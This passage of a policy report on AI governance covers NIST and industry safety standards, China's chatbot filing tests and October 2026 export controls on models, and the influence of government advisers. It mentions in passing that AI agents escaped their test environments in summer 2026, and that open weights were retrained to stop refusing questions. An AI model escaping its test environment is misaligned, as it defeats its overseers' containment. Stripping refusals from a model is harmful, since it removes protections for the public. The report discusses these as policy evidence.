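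| Duty to follow | None, unless a law or contract adds one | None, though SB 53 gives such practices some weight | A promise to the president |

NIST is slow even on an urgent subject. It held a public workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants from government, companies, universities and elsewhere. It published the findings in early November, after the summer's agent incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updated incident response guidance and new resources for model developers as future work.

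The companies, by contrast, gave themselves only 59 days, from 3 December to 31 January, to put minimum standards in place. NIST allows 90 days just for comments on its uplift draft, and that period ends three weeks after the companies' deadline. A small developer, a university or a hospital that will use the models can send NIST an objection but has no formal way to object to the companies' standards.

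The companies know their own systems, and a rough standard in January could prevent an incident in March. Speed is therefore a good reason to let them write the first version, but a weaker reason to let them keep the final version to themselves. NIST could base a zero draft on the companies' January texts, publish them and invite objections while the companies continued to apply them. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards* (Lane, 2026) addresses how to find out whether a standard achieves its aims, which NIST would also need to do. For the accord, a useful measure would be how often agents still escape their test environments.

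The auditors could also be more independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Trump's June order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the threshold for dangerous models and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, act as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. They could also audit the six companies, which write the standards and would otherwise choose who checks them, a position much like the director's. Developers would have to trust the centres with secret information about their models, and the government, which gives its own testing centre $10 million a year, would have to pay for the work.

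## 2023 to 2026: China's standards and export rules for models

Chinese officials rely on a recommended national standard when they decide which chatbot services to approve, so a Chinese company whose chatbot fails the standard's tests will struggle to launch it in China. An American company, by contrast, can sell its model even if it ignores NIST's guidance. The Chinese approval system controls what chatbots tell the public but has left developers largely free to publish weights. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on the most capable models, under which new open releases would need a licence.

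### Permission to offer a chatbot

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued rules for generative AI services in July 2023. The rules took effect on 15 August and apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, counted an earlier draft among China's three most concrete regulations on algorithms and AI, all of which aim to control information. The final text was milder, calling for effective measures to improve the truth and accuracy of training data, where the draft had required developers to guarantee both.

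A company whose service could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots, must file it with the CAC before launch:

1. The company tests its training data and the model's answers, or pays someone else to do so, and writes a security assessment.
2. It sends the assessment to the CAC's provincial office, together with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords.
3. Provincial officials review the papers, try out the model and pass the application to the national office.
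4. If the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list, and the company displays the filing number to users.

By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed this process. A product that only calls an approved model goes through a shorter registration with the provincial office. The full procedure works much like a licence, although the government calls it a "filing". The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot with large batches of questions.

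### The numerical tests

In February 2024, about six months after the rules took effect, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published a technical document that turned them into tests with pass marks. A revised version became the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025 and keeps the main tests. The "T" in its number means the standard is recommended, but applicants follow it because the CAC expects their assessments to meet it.

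The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state; discrimination; commercial wrongdoing; violations of people's rights; and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A developer may not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The other main tests are these:

| What the developer tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
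|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 random items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions, from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions, from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

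Suppose a start-up wants to launch a chatbot. Its reviewers check 4,000 items of data and find 52 unacceptable, so 98.7% pass, and the software check gives a similar result. The model answers 930 of 1,000 test questions acceptably, or 93%. It refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96%. But the model fails because it also refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 7%.

The last test covers subjects such as Chinese history, culture and political institutions, which a nervous developer would be tempted to block entirely. The start-up could shorten its keyword list, but then the model might answer more of the forbidden questions, and it can answer only three more and still pass the refusal test. Chance also affects the result. With 300 questions, the margin of error on a 96% refusal rate is about two percentage points, so a slightly worse model could pass.

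These tests are much more specific than anything in Europe's EN 18286 or NIST's risk framework, and officials can check the results quickly. But they mostly measure whether a chatbot is politically and socially acceptable. The list of risks has no separate category for biological weapons or hacking, so a model could pass every test and still be dangerous in the ways that worry the American and British testing institutes.

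The tests also do little to control how people use downloaded weights. The 2023 rules exclude developers that don't offer a service to the Chinese public, so publishing a model does not alone appear to require a filing. DeepSeek needs approval for its chatbot in China, but a company in Germany can run the same model without the chatbot's filters and train the model to stop refusing questions. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided.

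### TC260's advice on open models

TC260 deals with open models more directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it published in September 2024 and revised a year later. The revised version warns that flaws in an open model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can use open models to train malicious ones. It also covers the risks of losing control of AI and of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends closer cooperation with open-source communities but sets no test that a developer must pass before publishing weights.

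Companies take part in this work. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent have belonged to TC260's working groups, and in 2016 the committee let Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and IBM help draft cybersecurity standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that policy researchers at large internet companies also helped shape earlier AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, together with officials, academics and journalists.

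Chinese national standards name the organisations and people that drafted them, whereas the employers of the experts on Europe's JTC 21 are mostly secret. But the names do not show whose views prevailed, and the CAC both guides the committee's work on AI and decides which services to approve.

### The export proposal of October 2026

China's export catalogue sorts technologies into three groups. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence to export restricted ones, and can freely export the rest if they register the contract (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*). On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them related to AI (商务部, 2026). The public had until 15 November to comment.

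The thresholds for large models have the most bearing on open weights. According to the magazine article by 荣 (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the core technology of a model would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train the model.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

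In 2023, President Biden chose the first figure for reporting. The ranking is more sensible because the threshold would rise as models improved, but it is less predictable. A developer can count a model's parameters before training, but the model's rank depends on what competitors release and on who compiles the ranking.

The proposal also covers agents, AI chip design and the fast connections inside large computing clusters. One threshold for agents is the ability to coordinate at least 60 of them at once, within limits on time and consistency. The ministries would restrict models trained on "important" Chinese data and ban exports of models trained on "core" data, the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. They would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws.

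How a company supplies a restricted model matters as much as what the model can do. The table follows the ministry's answers to reporters, which 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) reproduces in full:

| What the company does | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Lets people abroad use the model through an API, website or app | No export control |
| Relies on technology already public through open release or academic papers | No export control |
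| Publishes new technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs an unpublished model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

A company is supposed to receive an automatic licence almost as soon as it applies. An ordinary application takes much longer, because Chinese law gives the ministries up to 30 working days to decide before the company may begin substantive negotiations with its customer.

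American lawyers disagreed in June about whether a foreigner's use of a model counts as an export. The US Commerce Department treated foreign use of Fable 5 as an export when it forced Anthropic's models offline. Under China's rule, sending questions to a model on a Chinese server is not an export, because the user does not receive the restricted technology and it never leaves the country. China's rule is clearer, and it suits companies that sell API access abroad.

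The exemption for published technology protects past releases better than future ones. According to 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), models already released as open source fall outside the controls, while new releases can get automatic licences. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters, but ERNIE is closed, so it cannot use the exemption. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten according to 荣, but its weights are already public under the MIT licence.

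### Registration before the rules are final

Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies. This includes exports already under way. The requirement applies when companies transfer ownership, license technology for use abroad or come under foreign control, and it lasts until the final revised catalogue takes effect.

Each company must judge whether its technology is on the list. The form asks who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. A company selling a private copy of its model to a bank in Singapore can answer these questions easily, but a developer that publishes weights for the whole world has no particular recipient and often no price, and the notice does not explain what it should write. Two lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft told 玉渊谭天, a social media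 account affiliated with the state broadcaster, that they were now waiting to see whether clearer instructions would follow (*“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, 2026).

The part of the registration duty that covers foreign control probably has little to do with open weights. 荣 connects the proposal to Manus, an AI agent whose developers moved their headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell the company to Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China prohibited the sale in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would remain independent. Registration would let officials learn of such a deal earlier.

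### How Chinese developers have responded

The public record is thin, and most of it comes from state-linked media:

| Developer | Response by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Registered, and completed an open release and overseas licensing |
| MiniMax | Registered, and completed an open release and overseas licensing |
| Moonshot | No public statement on the proposal; published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November |
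| Alibaba | No public statement on the proposal |
| Z.AI | No public statement on the proposal; released GLM-5.4 in November |

玉渊谭天 made the two registrations public on 22 October. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers some recent and upcoming models, both for open release and for licensing abroad. Officials therefore seem to accept registrations for open releases even though the form suits them poorly. DeepSeek also kept publishing its technology. On 20 October it open-sourced the software it uses to run its models, according to a headline on the news site that carried 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026).

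Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, so it presumably exceeds the size threshold. Moonshot has not said whether it registered the model. Either way, the new registration duty did not stop it from publishing the weights, even though the model is skilled at hacking.

The companies may have influenced the rules despite their public silence. The commerce ministry says it consulted leading companies before publishing the draft, and the two lawyers said that officials had adjusted some of the AI thresholds over several months and adopted many of the companies' suggestions. This is plausible, since exporters would want the exemptions for API access and published models. But outsiders cannot compare the companies' requests with the result, as they could with American developers' submissions on Trump's AI Action Plan. The notice invites comments by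 email, fax or post and does not promise to publish them.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The October proposal is considerably milder, because it does not restrict API access and makes open release easy.

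### Why China supports open release and wants control

Open weights have benefited China. Developers abroad have adopted Chinese models because they are cheap and good, and a company that builds its products on Qwen needs an American supplier less. The government also presents open release as a way to share technology with poorer countries. In August 2026 the CAC issued a plan for 2026 to 2030 to help Chinese digital and AI companies compete internationally. Trivium China, a research firm, discussed the plan in a podcast.

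The commerce ministry gives misuse as a main reason for the new controls, fearing that terrorists or hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code against infrastructure or defence systems. 玉渊谭天 also cites the need to protect sensitive data and the hardware behind AI. It adds a strategic reason, which is that China now leads in more technologies and so has more to lose when they leave the country. Meta's position changed in much the same way when the company began to expect to build one of the best models.

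These aims conflict more over weights than over chips or data. China can keep a chip design secret while encouraging companies to publish models. But if a model is good at writing malicious code, publishing it serves the first aim and works against the second. It is unclear whether officials would treat such a general-purpose model as prohibited malicious-code technology, restricted flaw-finding technology, or neither.

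玉渊谭天 partly answers this by arguing that open weights let many more researchers and governments test models for danger, because testing costs far less than training. That is true, and CAISI and its British counterpart have tested Kimi models in this way. But testing would prevent harm only if it happened before release, and a licence granted almost immediately leaves no time for it. Under the proposal as drafted, the government would learn about dangerous open releases, but little would be done to stop them.

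### What could happen to the supply

If officials grant automatic licences as promised, the rules should barely reduce the supply of open models and might help smaller exporters, since a known procedure is usually easier to plan for. The founder of one start-up told 财联社 that unclear limits had made companies cautious about business abroad, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had now given others an example to follow. This is weak evidence, because the founder was anonymous and spoke to a Chinese financial outlet during a campaign of official reassurance.

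The greater change is that Beijing would be able to tighten the controls later without writing a new law. It could keep the catalogue as it is and stop making licences automatic for models above a certain level. The legislature has included an AI law in its plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that no official draft exists. Officials could also favour some countries. The ministry says the controls do not target anyone, yet it promises easier technology exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed.

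Developers might also hold back their best models without being ordered to. A company that expected trouble over a new model could offer it only through an API, which needs no export licence and earns money. This would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary commercial decision. The American chip rule of November gives Chinese companies another reason to publish less often.

Even if releases of Chinese open-weight models stopped completely, a hospital could keep running K3.1 Pro, but it would need another source for better models. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo was 84 days further behind the best closed models than K3.1 Pro was in early December, so the immediate loss would be about three months of progress. The loss could grow because American companies would face less competition from free Chinese models and have less reason to release good free models of their own.

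## 2023 to 2026: what government advisers changed

Chinese officials consulted companies in private before they proposed export controls on AI models, so outsiders can't tell who persuaded them of what. Advisers to the American, French and British governments have left more evidence. An adviser can change policy in four main ways, and each needs a different kind of proof:

| What the adviser does | Evidence that would show it | What is not enough |
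|---|---|---|
| Drafts the text | Drafts or witnesses that connect the adviser to wording in the final version | A signature on the finished document |
| Chooses whom the government hears | Meetings or appointments the adviser arranged, and a decision that reflects what those people asked for | Friends in the industry |
| Frames the problem | Officials who take up the adviser's argument after hearing it and had not used it before | An adviser and a president who say the same thing |
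| Blocks a proposal | A proposal close to approval, an intervention, and a halt that people involved attribute to it | Public opposition to something that later fails |

An adviser's praise for a decision does not prove that the adviser influenced it, either. David Sacks, President Trump's best-known AI adviser, welcomed the White House accord in September 2026, but that does not show that he helped write it. Even when there is good evidence that an adviser contributed, the government might still have made the same decision without that contribution.

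### The authors of the Action Plan

Four advisers had the most visible roles in Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan. David Sacks, an investor who runs the firm Craft Ventures, became the White House's "AI and crypto czar" at the start of Trump's term, a temporary post limited to 130 days' work a year. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reported that he left it in March 2026 to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a committee of outside experts. The other co-chair is Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, who was an executive at the data company Scale before he returned to government in 2025.

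Sriram Krishnan, previously at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, became senior policy adviser on AI. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, joined the White House science office in April 2025. He was the main staff drafter of the plan and left in August, a few weeks after its publication.

The evidence that Ball helped draft the plan is therefore strong. It is also fairly good for Sacks, whom a New York Times investigation, *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), names as one of the plan's authors. Krishnan's contribution is harder to identify.

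It is much less clear that these four changed the government's position on open weights. Biden's officials had already advised against restrictions in July 2024. That same month, the Republican Party's platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and then-Senator JD Vance warned at a hearing that large companies might use safety fears to obtain rules that protected them. Trump did not choose Sacks until December. The drafters probably had more say over details, such as keeping government tests of frontier models without setting a threshold for restricting weights. Outsiders cannot tell who decided this without seeing the earlier drafts.

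Sacks had a clearer part in the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. NPR, in a report carried by The Public's Radio, called him its architect and said the White House had shelved the idea the first few times he proposed it. The order also directed Sacks and Kratsios to prepare a proposal for a federal law. But OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for such an order for months, and Trump had publicly demanded a single federal standard. Sacks's persistence may explain the order's timing and wording better than it explains why Trump wanted one. By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden the state laws.

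### Moves between government and companies

Ball later joined OpenAI, where he argued that open weights discourage investment in new models, although the plan he had drafted encouraged companies to publish their models' weights. Both positions could be sincere, since a staff drafter writes policy that superiors have to approve. For the same reason, having drafted a text is weak evidence of a person's own priorities.

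Some officials from the Biden administration also moved to the industry. Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, a national security official, both joined Anthropic. In a post that received nearly 60 million views, Sacks claimed that Biden's AI staff had gone to the company "as soon as the admin was over" (reproduced in MRC Free Speech America, 2026).

Officials who expect to work for a company may be reluctant to offend it while in office. However, both OpenAI and Anthropic signed the best-known agreement from Kelly's time at the institute, on access to new models, and it gave Anthropic no obvious advantage over its main competitor. A better sign of favouritism would be a decision that helped one company and that officials could not justify on other grounds.

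### Sacks's investments and waivers

Sacks sold some investments to take the job. Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks and Craft Ventures had disposed of more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. He also gave up stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI. But The New York Times counted 708 remaining technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His filings listed 438 as software or hardware companies, although those companies advertised their AI work.

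A federal criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless the government grants a waiver. Sacks received two waivers, one in March 2025 for crypto and one in June for AI. The Lever quotes the first, which covers matters "of general applicability", meaning policies for a whole industry rather than decisions about one company.

Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance. Sacks replied on his podcast that selling his holdings had cost him a lot of money and that the Office of Government Ethics had found no conflict. The dispute is hard for outsiders to settle. The White House counsel signed the crypto waiver a month after Trump fired the ethics office's director. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators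 complained that the public could not check that waiver's claims because Sacks's financial disclosure form was not available.

Sacks could profit from his advice through his investments, but he might have given the same advice without them. His investments also wouldn't all benefit from the same policy on open weights, since a start-up that builds on free models gains when more companies publish them, while one that sells its own closed model loses customers. The Times' evidence on access is more useful for judging his influence. The newspaper found that Sacks gave technology executives unusual access to the White House and helped remove obstacles for their companies, which could bring NVIDIA and others as much as $200 billion in new sales. But NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also met Trump directly, so some of those sales might have happened without Sacks.

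### The order that Sacks helped to delay

On 20 May 2026 the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign the order on voluntary testing the next afternoon. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air. Sacks no longer worked on the White House staff, but according to an official cited in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), he had called the president that morning "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it".

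This is close to proof that Sacks blocked the order, because the text was ready, he intervened, and an official linked his call to the cancellation. But the official was anonymous, and Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation. PYMNTS noted that Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed for a delay. One of Axios' sources thought the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". According to Semafor, the industry's critics succeeded because they could appeal to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

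Advisers who favoured testing soon recovered most of what they had lost. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, with bringing the order back to a meeting on 1 June. Sacks joined by phone, and Trump approved the order that night. Large AI companies had told officials that the White House could not put off a decision forever. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that the final text was nearly identical to the leaked draft.

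The opponents' gains were therefore a twelve-day delay and a cut in the maximum review from 90 days to 30. The shorter review matters because a small testing office can find less in one month than in three. But Sacks did not stop government testing, since the order he had helped to halt became policy with its main parts intact.

Sacks's argument against licensing may have had more effect than his phone call. In March, he accused Anthropic of wanting a "permissioning regime" for chips and models (MRC Free Speech America, 2026). The draft that leaked in May already ruled out any mandatory licence for new models, so its drafters had expected the objection before he called. Many others in the industry also opposed licensing, so Sacks's own influence on the draft cannot be measured.

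Supporters of testing also had allies outside the White House. Days before the planned signing, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from his movement urged the president to make tests mandatory. Ball and Frazier had proposed a voluntary early-testing period much like the one in the order.

### Is scrutiny of open weights regulatory capture?

Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture since at least October 2025. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported his claim that the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" because the company agreed with the administration on many subjects, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In March 2026 Sacks conceded that Anthropic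 might be motivated by ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors. His argument could still hold, because even a sincere company could obtain rules that only large developers can follow.

In July, as the White House considered how to respond to Kimi K3, Axios reported that Sacks and other critics had extended the charge to open weights, arguing that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release their models. A month later, Sacks warned that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and would leave models waiting for approval while China's developers went ahead.

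Dario Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Amodei pointed to exemptions for companies with low revenue or small training budgets, and for less capable models. He also wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks.

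These exemptions work well for universities and start-ups, but less well for the strongest open models, which come from companies large enough to be covered. If a law required developers to keep control of a model after release, an exemption for small firms would not help Meta or Amazon publish an open one. A requirement to test open and closed models before release, which Amodei asked for in July, would be much easier to defend, because it would delay open developers but still let them publish a model that passed.

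Sacks's charge also has a weakness, because companies can gain from the absence of rules too. Zuckerberg and Marc Andreessen, whose companies have an interest in open models, both sit on the council that Sacks co-chairs.

In August the administration exempted open weights from its testing framework, in line with Sacks's argument, but it is uncertain whether he caused the exemption. The accounts of it came from anonymous sources who did not say who had proposed it. The exemption also followed an open letter from much of the industry and tests in which open models lagged. Kratsios's influence is equally hard to isolate. He publicly accused Moonshot of copying an American model, but he was speaking as the administration's spokesman on the subject, and Bessent was making similar threats.

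Staff changes provide some indirect evidence that advisers affected which options the president considered. The plans against Chinese open models returned in July after some of the officials who had opposed them left. But no ban had followed by mid-October, so other obstacles remained.

### Cédric O and Mistral

Cédric O is a more direct case of an adviser with a stake in the outcome. He was France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022 and became a founding shareholder and adviser of Mistral a year later. According to French press reports, he paid less than €200 for shares that were worth about €23 million by the end of 2023, after investors had bought into the company at a much higher price.

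In June 2023, O helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the draft AI Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. That September, the French government appointed him to its committee on generative AI, together with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. Two months later, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with self-regulation. O was advising the government on AI while he owned part of a company that the rules would affect.

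This is strong evidence about whom the government heard, but O's effect on the Act is less certain. Germany had its own AI developer to protect, Aleph Alpha, and President Emmanuel Macron openly argued that Europe should not regulate technology it had yet to produce. The final text exempted open-source models from some duties, which helped Mistral, but Hugging Face, GitHub and several non-profit groups had also asked for better treatment of open source. The three governments did not get their main demand, because the Act contains binding duties for all general-purpose models.

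France's rules against former ministers lobbying their old colleagues did not stop the government from inviting O onto a committee. Requiring members to leave the room during discussions of matters in which they had a financial stake would have kept O's knowledge available and removed much of the conflict of interest.

### Matt Clifford in Britain

Matt Clifford, a British investor who co-founded the start-up programme Entrepreneur First, served governments of both main parties. In 2023 he was one of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's two representatives for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and leading developers agreed to work together on testing new models. He helped decide whom to invite, including the contested invitation to China, though Sunak made the final choice.

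Keir Starmer's government then asked Clifford to write the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. When it appeared in January 2025, ministers said they would take forward all 50 of its recommendations, including more support for independent testing of AI systems. Clifford became Starmer's adviser on AI opportunities and left the role that summer.

This text is unusually easy to trace from a named author to a government's reply, but the government's acceptance does not prove that Clifford changed each policy. For example, the plan recommended loosening copyright rules so that developers could train models on more material, but the government had begun consulting on that change a month before it published the plan. Creative workers also objected to an investor in technology companies advising on copyright. The best evidence of influence would be a recommendation that ministers had not already planned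 but then adopted and funded.

### Other explanations

Chinese competition explains a great deal of American policy on open weights. DeepSeek released R1 before the Action Plan, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 before the industry letter and the exemption. But competition did not determine how officials responded. After K3, Bessent wanted to hold Chinese models to the same standards as American ones, while Sacks told Axios that the danger lay in "bureaucratic controls". Advisers seem to matter most in such cases, when people agree on what has happened but not on what to do about it.

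Security incidents better explain why an administration that disliked regulation returned to testing. The officials behind the May order worried that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could damage critical infrastructure, and the accord followed a summer in which models escaped their test environments. Bessent and Wiles could cite these events in an argument they would probably have lost in 2025.

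Company lobbying is harder to separate from advice, because the same people often did both. Sacks passed on the industry's objections in May, and Trump signed in June partly because he felt enough companies accepted a 30-day review. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had favoured the order that Sacks opposed. Because the companies were divided, even if lobbying money decided the matter, it would be difficult to say which company's spending was responsible.

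Trump's own opinions limited what advisers could change. In September 2026 he called fears that AI could threaten human existence a hoax and promised not to allow a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026). An adviser who wanted mandatory licences would have had little chance of persuading him. Within those limits he changed course quickly, and Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that policy depended on whomever he had spoken to last. This gives advisers considerable power over immediate decisions but less over which policies are still in force six months later.

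### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, in charge of a new AI task force. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) describes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as leading it with Clayton. Its members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

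Trump wanted the group to consult consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. Before the group first met, Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that the group would assess risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

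The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. Gold reported in Semafor that this gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to do its work. It was supposed to report to Trump and Wiles, but Wiles has since left. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes her as the person who had coordinated the agencies' work on AI for eight months. She was also one of the officials who rescued the testing order in June.

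At its first meeting, the Force asked PCAST for a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. Sacks and Kratsios will therefore oversee the report. Zuckerberg is on the council, though Meta has promised under the accord to submit to outside audits. The council's technical knowledge is useful, but its members will describe risks that could lead to rules for their own companies.

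The arrangement could also produce better evidence of influence than any earlier case. If the White House publishes both the council's report and the Force's, anyone can see which recommendations Clayton's group adopted, weakened or ignored. If it keeps them private, as it did with the testing framework, the evidence will again be anonymous officials' accounts of who called the president.
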